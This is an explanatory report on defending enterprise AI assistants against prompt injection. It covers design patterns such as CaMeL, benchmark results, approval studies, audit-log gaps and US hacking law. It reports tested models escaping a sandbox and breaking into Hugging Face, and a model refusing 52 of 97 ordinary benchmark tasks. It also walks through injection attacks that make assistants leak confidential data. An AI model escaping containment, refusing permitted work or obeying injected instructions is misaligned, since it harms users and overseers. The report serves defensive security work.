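Even a sandbox built for dangerous work can fail. In July 2026, the broadcaster DW reported OpenAI's disclosure that models being tested had escaped a restricted environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software.

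### Separation between customers and within one

Vendors usually promise that one customer's data will not reach another. Cross, Atlassian's chief information security officer, makes this promise about Rovo in the announcement *New 'Rovo* and adds that the outside model providers don't store customers' prompts or train on them. These promises matter to operators, who can't inspect the vendor's machines and have to rely on contracts and audits.

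They would not have covered the Dialogflow flaw, which crossed from one chatbot to another within a project. Varonis did not show that it could reach another company's project. But a company may run a chatbot for store opening hours in the same project as one for insurance claims, and an attacker could then use a weakness in the first to get into the second. Until an operator has good reason to trust the vendor's internal separation, it can put chatbots with sensitive data in a separate project.

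A project is not a perfect boundary either. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes another Dialogflow fault, which could potentially have let a user with certain roles take over a project by importing a playbook. Google patched it on March 15, 2026. Putting the insurance chatbot in a separate project would have protected it from such a user, provided the user's account had no role there.

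### What isolation costs

Blocking an AI assistant from all outside contact prevents it from leaking data, but also from looking up a flight or reading a supplier's website. OpenAI makes this tradeoff explicit in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for business plans on February 13, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

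With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages. This prevents the kind of leak found in Rovo, because requests for stored copies never leave OpenAI's network, so an outsider's server receives no web address with data in it. However, search results may be old or missing, and ChatGPT can't display images from the web or download files. It also loses deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites. These limits would make the setting nearly unusable for an analyst who follows competitors' prices, but would hardly affect someone who summarizes personnel files all day.

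Lockdown Mode is meant to keep data from leaving, the last step of a prompt injection attack, but it does not stop the injection itself. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives the example of an uploaded file whose hidden instructions still make an answer wrong. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that the setting "looks really good to me."

Rovo's web settings are the nearest equivalent at Atlassian, though they cover less.

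| | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Rovo with web access off |
|---|---|---|
| State unless someone changes it | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Who can restrict employees | Workspace administrators, by role | Organization administrators |
| Public web pages | Stored copies only | None |
| Images from the web in answers | Not displayed | Not mentioned in the setting |
| Connected apps | Administrators choose the apps and actions | Separate settings |

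Connected apps are the largest gap in both. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn apps off, because some people can't work without them. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who can see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out than writing to one, though it can supply the data an attacker wants. For example, if ChatGPT can comment on a support ticket that customers can read, it can be misled into posting a confidential figure there without contacting any unapproved server. Varonis makes a similar point about SearchLeak, in which Copilot had no internet access of its own.

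Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, also keeps its network access in Lockdown Mode. Separate settings let the operator list the sites it may contact and the kinds of request it may make. The list of sites is more important. Limiting Codex to requests that only read pages would not be enough, because Rovo lost its data through such a request.

To turn Rovo off, administrators can block its AI features for each Atlassian app. If a site has several Jira apps, they need to block the features on every one, according to Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise*. Otherwise, The Hacker News explains, Rovo's chat and search stay available through any app they miss.

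Both vendors therefore leave the connections open by default and let customers close them, as Microsoft does with its option to keep outside emails out of Copilot. There is a reasonable case for this, since most requests are harmless and people buy assistants for their connections. OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and recommends it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations.

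That group seems too narrow for an enterprise. The damage from a misled assistant depends on what its user can read, and an accounts clerk with access to every customer's records may expose more than a famous executive. An operator could first restrict the assistants of employees with the broadest access, then restore web access or individual apps where someone can name a task that needs them.

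## Designs that limit what a misled model can do

Attackers in a Gray Swan competition misled all 13 leading models tested, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 272,000 attacks, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026). Newer models are misled less often, but an operator should still assume that some email will eventually mislead the assistant, and limit what the assistant can do when that happens.

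Suppose a customer emails an account manager to ask when an order will arrive. The answer is in a message from the company's warehouse, so the manager tells the assistant to find it and reply. The customer's email may contain instructions for the assistant. The manager's mailbox also contains a finance report that shows the profit margin on the order, which the customer should not see.

### Privileges that drop with the source of the text

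David C of the NCSC recommends an "attractively simple" rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If W is the set of people whose text the model has read, the assistant may use resource r for user u only when

(u, r) ∈ R and (w, r) ∈ R for every w in W.

Bhatt and colleagues proposed a similar rule for shared conversations, but theirs checks the people who will read the assistant's output rather than the people who wrote its input.

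Once the assistant has opened the customer's email, it may do only what the customer could do. The customer can't search the manager's mailbox, so the assistant can't either. This stops an attack on the finance report, but it also stops the assistant from finding the delivery date.

The problem remains if the model searches the mailbox before opening the customer's email, because the manager's messages are then in its input when it reads the customer's text. Lowering its permissions would not remove them. The rule therefore works best if a separate model, with no private data and no tools, reads what strangers write.

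FIDES, a 2025 system that Girrens and Wang (2026) describe in *SPA*, enforces something close to this rule in software. It keeps a running label for everything the planning model has read and checks each tool call against that label.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination that made EchoLeak possible: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents such a leak.

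Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route for sending data out, but they can do this only in their own products. An employee who connects tools from several makers may restore that route. A single tool can also supply all three abilities the attack needs. Willison reports that GitHub's connector for AI assistants could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

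The trifecta describes data theft, so an operator who checks only for it will miss other harms, such as the false login request in bunq's app or a change to a merchant's payout account. Operators should also look for agents that read untrusted text and can change something important.

The operator cannot always remove one part. The account manager's request, for example, requires the assistant to read an outsider's email, search private mail and send a message to the outsider, so the operator can only control how these three steps affect one another.

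### Six design patterns and one reply

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to limit what a misled agent can do. They are based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

The strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the model only translates the manager's request into one action from a fixed list and never sees the results. It could open the customer's latest email or the order's tracking page for the manager. Because the model never reads the email, nothing in the email can mislead it, but it also can't write the reply. The pattern suits a support chatbot that mostly directs people to the right page.

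In plan-then-execute, the model fixes a list of steps before it reads any outside text. Here the steps are to open the customer's email, search the mailbox and reply to the customer. Injected instructions can't add a step, such as deleting messages or writing to someone else. They can still change what happens within a step, so the assistant might search for the profit margin and put it in the reply. The pattern also rules out tasks where the right next step depends on what a document says.

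The map-reduce pattern gives each message to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a narrow kind of answer. One model could return the order number from the customer's email, and others could each return a delivery date or nothing. An ordinary program then puts the date into a standard reply. A malicious message can corrupt the answer of the model that reads it but can't affect how the other models read theirs. However, the assistant could not explain why the order is late, because the models may return only an order number or a date.

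A narrow answer can still cause harm. Zhou and Zhang describe a source that may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release. A "yes" can result in confidential data leaving the company, so the system also has to check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, allows longer text. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, but all outside content goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model can write a reply and store it under a name such as "draft 1", which the privileged model can then send without seeing the text. An instruction in the customer's email can't trigger a tool call, but if the quarantined model has also been given the finance report, the instruction can lead it to include the margin in the draft, and the privileged model has no way to detect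 this before sending it.

Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a program that can include conditions and repetition. The program could, for instance, look up a date in the warehouse if the mailbox contains none. On its own, this pattern still lets outside text alter the content of the reply, as a fixed list does.

The sixth pattern, context minimization, protects against users who try to mislead the model. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a discount, the system turns the request into a database query, discards the customer's words and has the model answer from the query's result. This pattern would do little for the account manager, who has nothing to gain from misleading an assistant that has only the manager's own access. It also makes the chatbot worse at handling requests whose exact wording matters.

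### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. It adds labels that control where data may go. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it handles a request. Applied to the account manager's, the steps are:

1. The privileged model reads the manager's request, but no email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
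2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The privileged model does not see the results.
3. When the program needs to extract something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer as a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and carries these labels over to anything computed from the value.
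5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code compares the labels with the call and allows or denies it. The system can also ask the user.

If the program computes a value v from v₁ to vₖ, then v has all of their sources, and only people who may read every one of them may read v:

readers(v) = readers(v₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(vₖ).

Suppose the company's policy is that each message may be read only by its sender and recipients, and that an email may go only to people who may read everything used to write it. If an injected instruction gets the margin into the draft, the readers of the draft are

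{manager, customer} ∩ {manager, finance} = {manager}.

The customer is not in this set, so the interpreter does not send the draft, however well the text disguises the figure. This check closes the gap in the dual LLM pattern.

The same policy also blocks the legitimate reply to the customer. Only the manager and the warehouse may read the message with the delivery date, so a draft that uses it can't go to the customer until somebody authorizes the disclosure. This authorization is called declassification. The equivalent for trust is endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected action, such as paying the account listed on an emailed invoice.

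Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defense against prompt injection that didn't rely on adding more AI. But its developers don't consider the problem solved. They acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approving exceptions.

### What later tests of CaMeL found

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands parts of a task to others. They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with simulated mail, banking, chat and travel tasks. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks for each model and design. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in the simulation. All figures in the table are percentages.

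| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

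The few attacks that got past CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. The first agent treated a web page or message as untrusted, but included its text in the instructions it wrote for a second agent. The second agent treated everything in those instructions as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data to the second agent separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains outside data.

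The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL and to 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without these defenses, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model might still mislead it. CaMeL's main advantage is that better wording doesn't help an attacker add a step to the plan.

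Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in completed tasks modest for the strongest models, which is fair for the additional drop from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL but less so for the total. GPT-5.5's completion rate was 20.6 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with no protection. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, and on the other 45 its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, the completion rate fell by 8 points for GPT-5.5 and 20.5 points for Fable 5.

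Most failures occurred because the model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

These tests used no policies, so they measured the effect of the fixed plan but not of the labels. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched on, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. Every attack failed in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without policies. *ToolFence* reports that CaMeL also took significantly longer than simpler defenses, because it has to write, run and sometimes rewrite a program for each task.

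### Information-flow systems from 2026

CaMeL's labels are one form of information-flow control. Many other systems use two labels, one for how secret a value is and one for how far its source can be trusted. A value v may go to tool t only when

secrecy(v) ≤ the secrecy allowed for t, and

trust(v) ≥ the trust required by t.

The first condition keeps the margin out of the customer's email. The second keeps a payment from going to an account number that came from a stranger's message.

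SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, applies both conditions to assistants that remember earlier work. In their example, a user asks on Monday for the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. SPA stores the details with their labels and shows the planning model only a description of them, so the account number is still marked as untrusted on Tuesday.

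Switching on labels reduced the attack success rate in AgentDojo's standard single-request tasks from 0.4% (four of 949 attacks) to 0.0%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Both versions fixed the plan in advance, which probably explains why so few attacks succeeded even without labels. The model, GPT-5.4 nano, was small, and a stronger one might find more plans that satisfy the rules.

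Garby and colleagues' breakdown of the banking attacks helps explain this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a step that the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user only asked for a summary. A fixed plan generally defeats these attacks. In the other 47, the plan already includes the step the attacker needs, so the defense has to control the values. Benchmarks in which most attacks need an extra step therefore understate how useful labels would be against an attacker who knows what the assistant usually does.

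They also found that the labels CaMeL uses to track data can miss information that a program reveals indirectly, for instance by skipping a step. Their alternative is a small programming language called LLMbda. Its labels come with a computer-checked proof that, roughly, changing only the untrusted input can't change a protected action, except by making the program stop. The guarantee holds only if the operator labels the sources correctly and puts checks on the sensitive tools.

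An LLMbda program can make an explicit exception by endorsing an untrusted value. With endorsement allowed, an agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay what it said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, both attacks failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind. The model chooses what to endorse before it reads any untrusted text, so an attacker can't influence the choice, but the model can still endorse too much.

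### Human approval

A person can approve exceptions to label-based restrictions. The account manager knows the customer is supposed to learn the delivery date and can approve the reply in a few seconds. Approval is useful only if the manager examines the request, and people seldom examine routine ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate may only reflect that most requests are safe, so an experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

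The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real employee. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check by a model. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. Adding a tired reviewer to an automated check may therefore help less than an operator expects, because both can miss the same commands.

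Better information helps a reviewer considerably. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report". The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. A reviewer who sees only the last step cannot know this.

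In their study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
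| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action, states its combined effect in plain words and links that statement to the evidence. Its advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The benefit of showing more than a short description is much clearer.

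Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a study where half the requests were unsafe. An office worker who sees one attack in several years will probably be less alert. Careful review also takes time, since 100 requests at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes.

People who face too many approval requests tend to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines more than trust. It suggests showing whether an action can be undone, so people can save their attention for actions that can't be.

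Operators can also have the assistant ask for approval less often. Zhou and Zhang propose grouping the tool calls that carry out one decision and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The account manager could approve telling this customer the delivery date for this order, and the assistant would not have to ask again before each step. If the recipient or the content changed, the approval would no longer apply.

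Labels can also give reviewers information they would otherwise lack. A notice that the draft uses the finance report would alert the manager to a hidden figure, which even a vigilant user might miss, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out. Such notices depend on accurate tracking. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test, and a reviewer would get no useful warning about the violations it missed.

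### What strict designs cost in flexibility

Companies buy agents largely because nobody has to specify the steps in advance, and a fixed plan gives up some of that advantage. Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL and SPA, which suggests that this objection is serious. Maintenance is another drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in a sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

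Some tasks are incompatible with these designs. If an employee asks an assistant to open a supplier's file and do whatever it says, the task requires letting the supplier choose the assistant's actions. Labeling the instructions as the supplier's doesn't determine whether the supplier should have that authority.

Many office tasks are less open-ended than this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a mail and calendar assistant should very rarely need outside text to determine which actions it takes or in what order. The delivery-date reply fits this description. A program can also allow for several outcomes in advance, although an outsider's text may then influence which one occurs. When permissions rule out one plan, the assistant can look for another that achieves the same result, such as analyzing records locally instead of sending them to an outside service.

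Whether the lost work is worth it depends mostly on what a successful attack would cost. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds during a task, L the loss if it does, v the value of completing the task, and Δ the drop in the share of tasks completed. If the strict design stops every attack, it pays for itself when

pL > Δv.

Take the 20.6-point drop for GPT-5.5 with multi-CaMeL, and suppose that a completed task is worth $20 and that one task in 10,000 would otherwise suffer a successful attack (both invented figures). The break-even loss is then

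0.206 × 20 / 0.0001 = $41,200.

An assistant that pays invoices or emails customer records could easily cause a loss of that size. One that only drafts notes from public web pages is unlikely to, so a company could reasonably let it choose its own steps.

The calculation treats a blocked task as a complete loss, which makes strict designs look worse than they are. The account manager can see when the assistant refuses to send the delivery date and can write the email in a minute or two, but may never find out if the assistant sends the profit margin to the customer.

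## Monitoring, vulnerability reports and legal responsibility

If the customer later quotes the profit margin in a negotiation, the company will want to know how it leaked. The account manager remembers asking only for a delivery date, and may have deleted the email that misled the assistant. The investigation will therefore depend on what the system recorded at the time.

### What a log needs to contain

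A copy of the sent reply would show that the figure left the company but not why. An investigator would also need the records in this table.

| Record | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|
| The user's identity, from the login session | The request came from the account manager's session |
| The user's own words | The manager asked only for a delivery date |
| Retrieved content and its source | The customer's email contained instructions, and the finance report was in the model's input |
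| Each tool call, with its values and result | The search that found the report, and the address that received the reply |
| Refusals by the model or a permission check | Earlier emails from the same customer had tried and failed |

These records usually come from separate systems, so they need a shared request number for an investigator to match them. The log also has to keep the user's words separate from text that the application fetched, or the company may blame an employee for an outsider's instructions. SearchLeak would have been hard to investigate because Copilot ran text from a link as though the employee had typed it.

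David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input, output and tool use. Operators also need to know what normal use looks like, because an assistant that opens 40 contracts in a minute may be under attack or may be preparing a routine quarterly report.

### Failed calls as an early warning

David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. One attempt to change a merchant's payout account to an unlisted one could be a typing error, but ten attempts in an hour, each with a different account number, are much less likely to be mistakes.

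A simple model shows when this helps. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the operator notices a failed attempt and stops the attacker. If attempts are independent and the attacker keeps trying, the operator stops the attack before it succeeds with probability

(1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting an attacker before they succeed is about 66%. If the chance of success rises to 50%, the chance of detection falls to 9%, because the attacker usually succeeds before failing often enough to be noticed. Monitoring is therefore most useful where other defenses already make most attacks fail. It is less useful against attackers who can practice on their own copy of the product, where the operator can't see their mistakes.

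Monitoring failed calls would probably not have revealed the Instagram takeovers, because Meta's tool accepted the attackers' requests and sent reset links to the addresses they supplied. The breach began on April 17, 2026, and Meta discovered it on May 31, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General. A nightly check comparing the addresses that received reset links with those already on the accounts could have revealed the problem much sooner. The recovery tool failed to make this comparison, but a separate program would not necessarily have had the same bug.

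If the 20,225 possible takeovers had been spread evenly over the 45 days, discovery after a week would have limited them to about 3,100. The method became widely known only on the last day, so the takeovers were probably concentrated near the end, and early discovery might have prevented even more.

### Gaps in Copilot's audit records

An audit log can also miss events when logging is switched on. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a gap that an employee of the security-training company found in July 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving any entry in the audit log. This could happen by chance, or a user could cause it deliberately.

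Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17. It did not assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw, and told Pistachio it had no plans to inform customers. It explained that customers did not have to install anything and that the flaw was rated below "critical". According to Pistachio, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

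Pistachio's warning that every Copilot customer's log is "probably wrong" goes further than its evidence, since Pistachio doesn't report how often entries went missing. But Microsoft's reason for staying silent is weak, because the fix could not restore missing entries. A hospital that relies on its log to show who opened a patient's file needs to know that the log may be incomplete for the period before the fix.

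Copilot's file reads are logged as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file openings by the user. Pistachio considers this correct, but an investigator who searches only for file openings will miss Copilot's reads even when the log is complete.

Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports a second gap, in the records of changes to agents. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. In late August 2025, Datadog found that Copilot Studio did not record certain changes to an agent's authentication, conversation logging, sharing and publication, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users without leaving a record of the change.

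Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of event appeared. In November, two of them were missing again. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem, while Datadog still found the logging of those two events unreliable.

Operators can check for such gaps much as Datadog did, by making a harmless change to a test agent, waiting a day and looking for the log entry. The November result is a good reason to repeat the check after the vendor updates its product. An alert for changes to authentication settings can't work if those changes aren't logged.

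### What full logging costs employees

A full log also records what employees type, including questions they might not raise with a colleague, such as how to word a complaint about a manager or whether an illness qualifies them for leave. If managers can browse these conversations, employees will stop asking such questions or take them to a private chatbot that the company can't monitor.

The log can expose confidential information because it contains the passages that the assistant retrieved. A support technician who is not allowed to open the salary file could read parts of it in the log. The operator can reduce this risk by storing a reference to the exact version of an internal document instead of its text. For outside emails and web pages, an investigator may need a copy, because a user can delete an email and an attacker can change or remove a page.

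Records of tool calls and permission decisions usually reveal less about a person than full conversations do, so an operator can keep them longer. The operator can also require a stated reason and a second person's approval before anyone opens an employee's conversations, and log each access. Deleting conversations early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If a company with Meta's timeline deleted conversations after 30 days, it would have lost those from the first two weeks of the attack by the time it discovered the breach.

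### When an employee asks for too much

If each of a company's 5,000 employees has one request refused a month, that makes 60,000 refusals a year, nearly all of them affecting people who are trying to do their jobs. The operator can't investigate each one, and an employee who gets a warning for an honest question will be less willing to report a real problem.

A northern sales employee who asks once for a southern customer's contract may have forgotten that access is limited by region. The assistant can explain the rule and say who can grant access. If many employees make the same request, the permissions may be too narrow for their work. An employee who asks out of curiosity what the assistant can see also needs little more than an explanation, provided they don't probe further.

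If the employee tries again with a false reason, claims to be a colleague, or works through a list of southern customers, the security team should preserve the log, limit the account's access if necessary, and ask for an explanation before deciding on discipline. It should also rule out an outsider's instructions or a stolen login.

The wording of a request can help establish intent. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) gives the example of a string of letters and symbols added to a request to get past a model's restrictions, which few people would type by accident. Ordinary wording is less reliable evidence that someone meant no harm, since the people who took over Instagram accounts made ordinary requests.

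An authorized test may look the same as a theft in the logs. The tester therefore needs written permission before starting that names the accounts, systems and dates. The test should use invented records where possible. An operator's permission may not be enough to test a vendor's service. Microsoft, for example, requires penetration tests of its systems to follow its rules of engagement. If someone says only afterwards that the access was a test, the company should still treat it as unauthorized, even though the claim may be true.

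If the assistant did return the record, the operator has to fix the missing check regardless of the employee's motive, because someone with a worse motive could make the same request.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

A vendor may not classify such a flaw as a vulnerability when an employee or researcher reports it. Microsoft's published criteria rate a prompt injection by its effect on security. The rating is "critical" if an attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is "important" if the user has to click or take part in some other way. The criteria don't count extracting a service's system prompt as a vulnerability.

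Microsoft uses these ratings as guidelines. It rated SearchLeak critical, even though the table alone would have rated it "important" because the attack needed a click.

In January 2026, the engineer John Russell publicly disputed Microsoft's rejection of four reports about Copilot. According to the security company TecnetOne, the reports described direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way to bypass a limit on file types, and a way to run commands in Copilot's isolated environment. Microsoft replied that the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorized data or higher privileges. Russell objected that Microsoft could not attribute the behavior to an unavoidable limitation of language models, because Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs.

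Russell's comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have checked its inputs better, but it doesn't show that anyone gained unauthorized access, which was the question Microsoft had asked. Microsoft's classification seems right on the facts TecnetOne reports. For the commands, however, that classification depends entirely on the isolation, which Google's Dialogflow chatbots lacked.

Microsoft's position is weaker in the case described in Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*. Tenable found that an outsider could place text in a software project that led the coding assistant to follow the outsider's instructions on a developer's computer. The attack did not work every time, and some actions needed the developer's approval. Tenable rated it medium. In October 2025, Microsoft replied that the problem was not a security vulnerability because Workspace Trust, a feature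 that asks developers whether they trust a project folder, should deal with it. Tenable lists no planned fix.

Microsoft's argument has some merit, because a developer who trusts a malicious folder may run harmful code from it even without an assistant. But a developer might also trust a folder only to read it with the assistant's help. Tenable warns that people may approve actions quickly without understanding them, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. An outsider whose instructions run with the developer's access has crossed a boundary, even if the developer clicked "trust" first.

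Asking whether an attack crossed a security boundary helps sort vulnerability reports, since otherwise any odd output from a support chatbot, such as a poem, would count as a security flaw. This test works less well when the harm comes from what the assistant tells its user, as with the false login request in bunq's app.

Vendors differ widely in which reports they accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% had policies that mentioned AI risks. Of these policies, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. A safe harbor, which protects researchers who follow the rules from legal action, appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

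An operator needs to define "vulnerability" more broadly than its vendor does. If a company connects an assistant to payroll with a service account and omits the permission check, the vendor may reasonably answer that its product works as designed, but the company still has to fix the leak.

### US law after Van Buren

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it illegal to obtain information from a computer by deliberately entering it without permission or by exceeding authorized access. The US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a Georgia police sergeant who used his valid login to look up a license plate for money.

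The Court decided that this did not violate the Act. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) explains that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using a permitted part for a bad purpose does not exceed authorized access. The Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down.

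The test resembles asking whether the pair (user, record) is in R, the set of permitted pairs, but the Court did not decide what determines R. A footnote quoted by Lawfare leaves open whether limits in contracts and policies count, or only technical ones. This matters for the northern sales employee because delegated access sets a technical limit, but with a service account the only limits may be a company policy and a line in the system prompt.

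Kilovaty argues that deliberately bypassing a code-based restriction through prompt injection is access without authorization, and compares it to SQL injection. He acknowledges that the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a "speed bump" complicates this argument. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view, that bypassing a filter on content one lawfully possesses looks like misuse of permitted access.

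Both arguments are mainly about people who get a model to produce forbidden content, such as malicious code. The *Mirage* argument is convincing there, because the user is already allowed to use the whole model. It is weaker for a salary file that the employee does not have, stored in a database closed to them. Kilovaty's comparison with SQL injection fits the salary file better than it fits his own examples. Even so, a court may see a system prompt that the model sometimes ignores as something that hinders access rather than blocks it.

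Indirect prompt injection fits the Act less well. In the student article *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna points out that the outsider only writes text, and the assistant then opens files it is allowed to open. On a strict reading of *Van Buren*, nobody has bypassed an access restriction. Another part of the Act covers knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage, but Khanna considers it uncertain whether ordinary language hidden in a web page qualifies.

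Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shopped on Amazon's website for customers, and a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. It reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

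By that reasoning, an employee could not easily escape responsibility by saying that the assistant fetched the file. Responsibility is less clear when an email containing injected instructions causes the access, because the outsider who sent the email, not the employee using the tool, intended it.

The ruling is also narrow. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court assessed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed, at an early stage of the case, under the CFAA and a similar California law. In this case, Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's computer, which made the connection to Amazon. Many enterprise AI tools connect directly from the vendor's servers, and Cooley expects such designs to carry more legal risk. The court also left open claims based on contracts or other kinds of wrongdoing.

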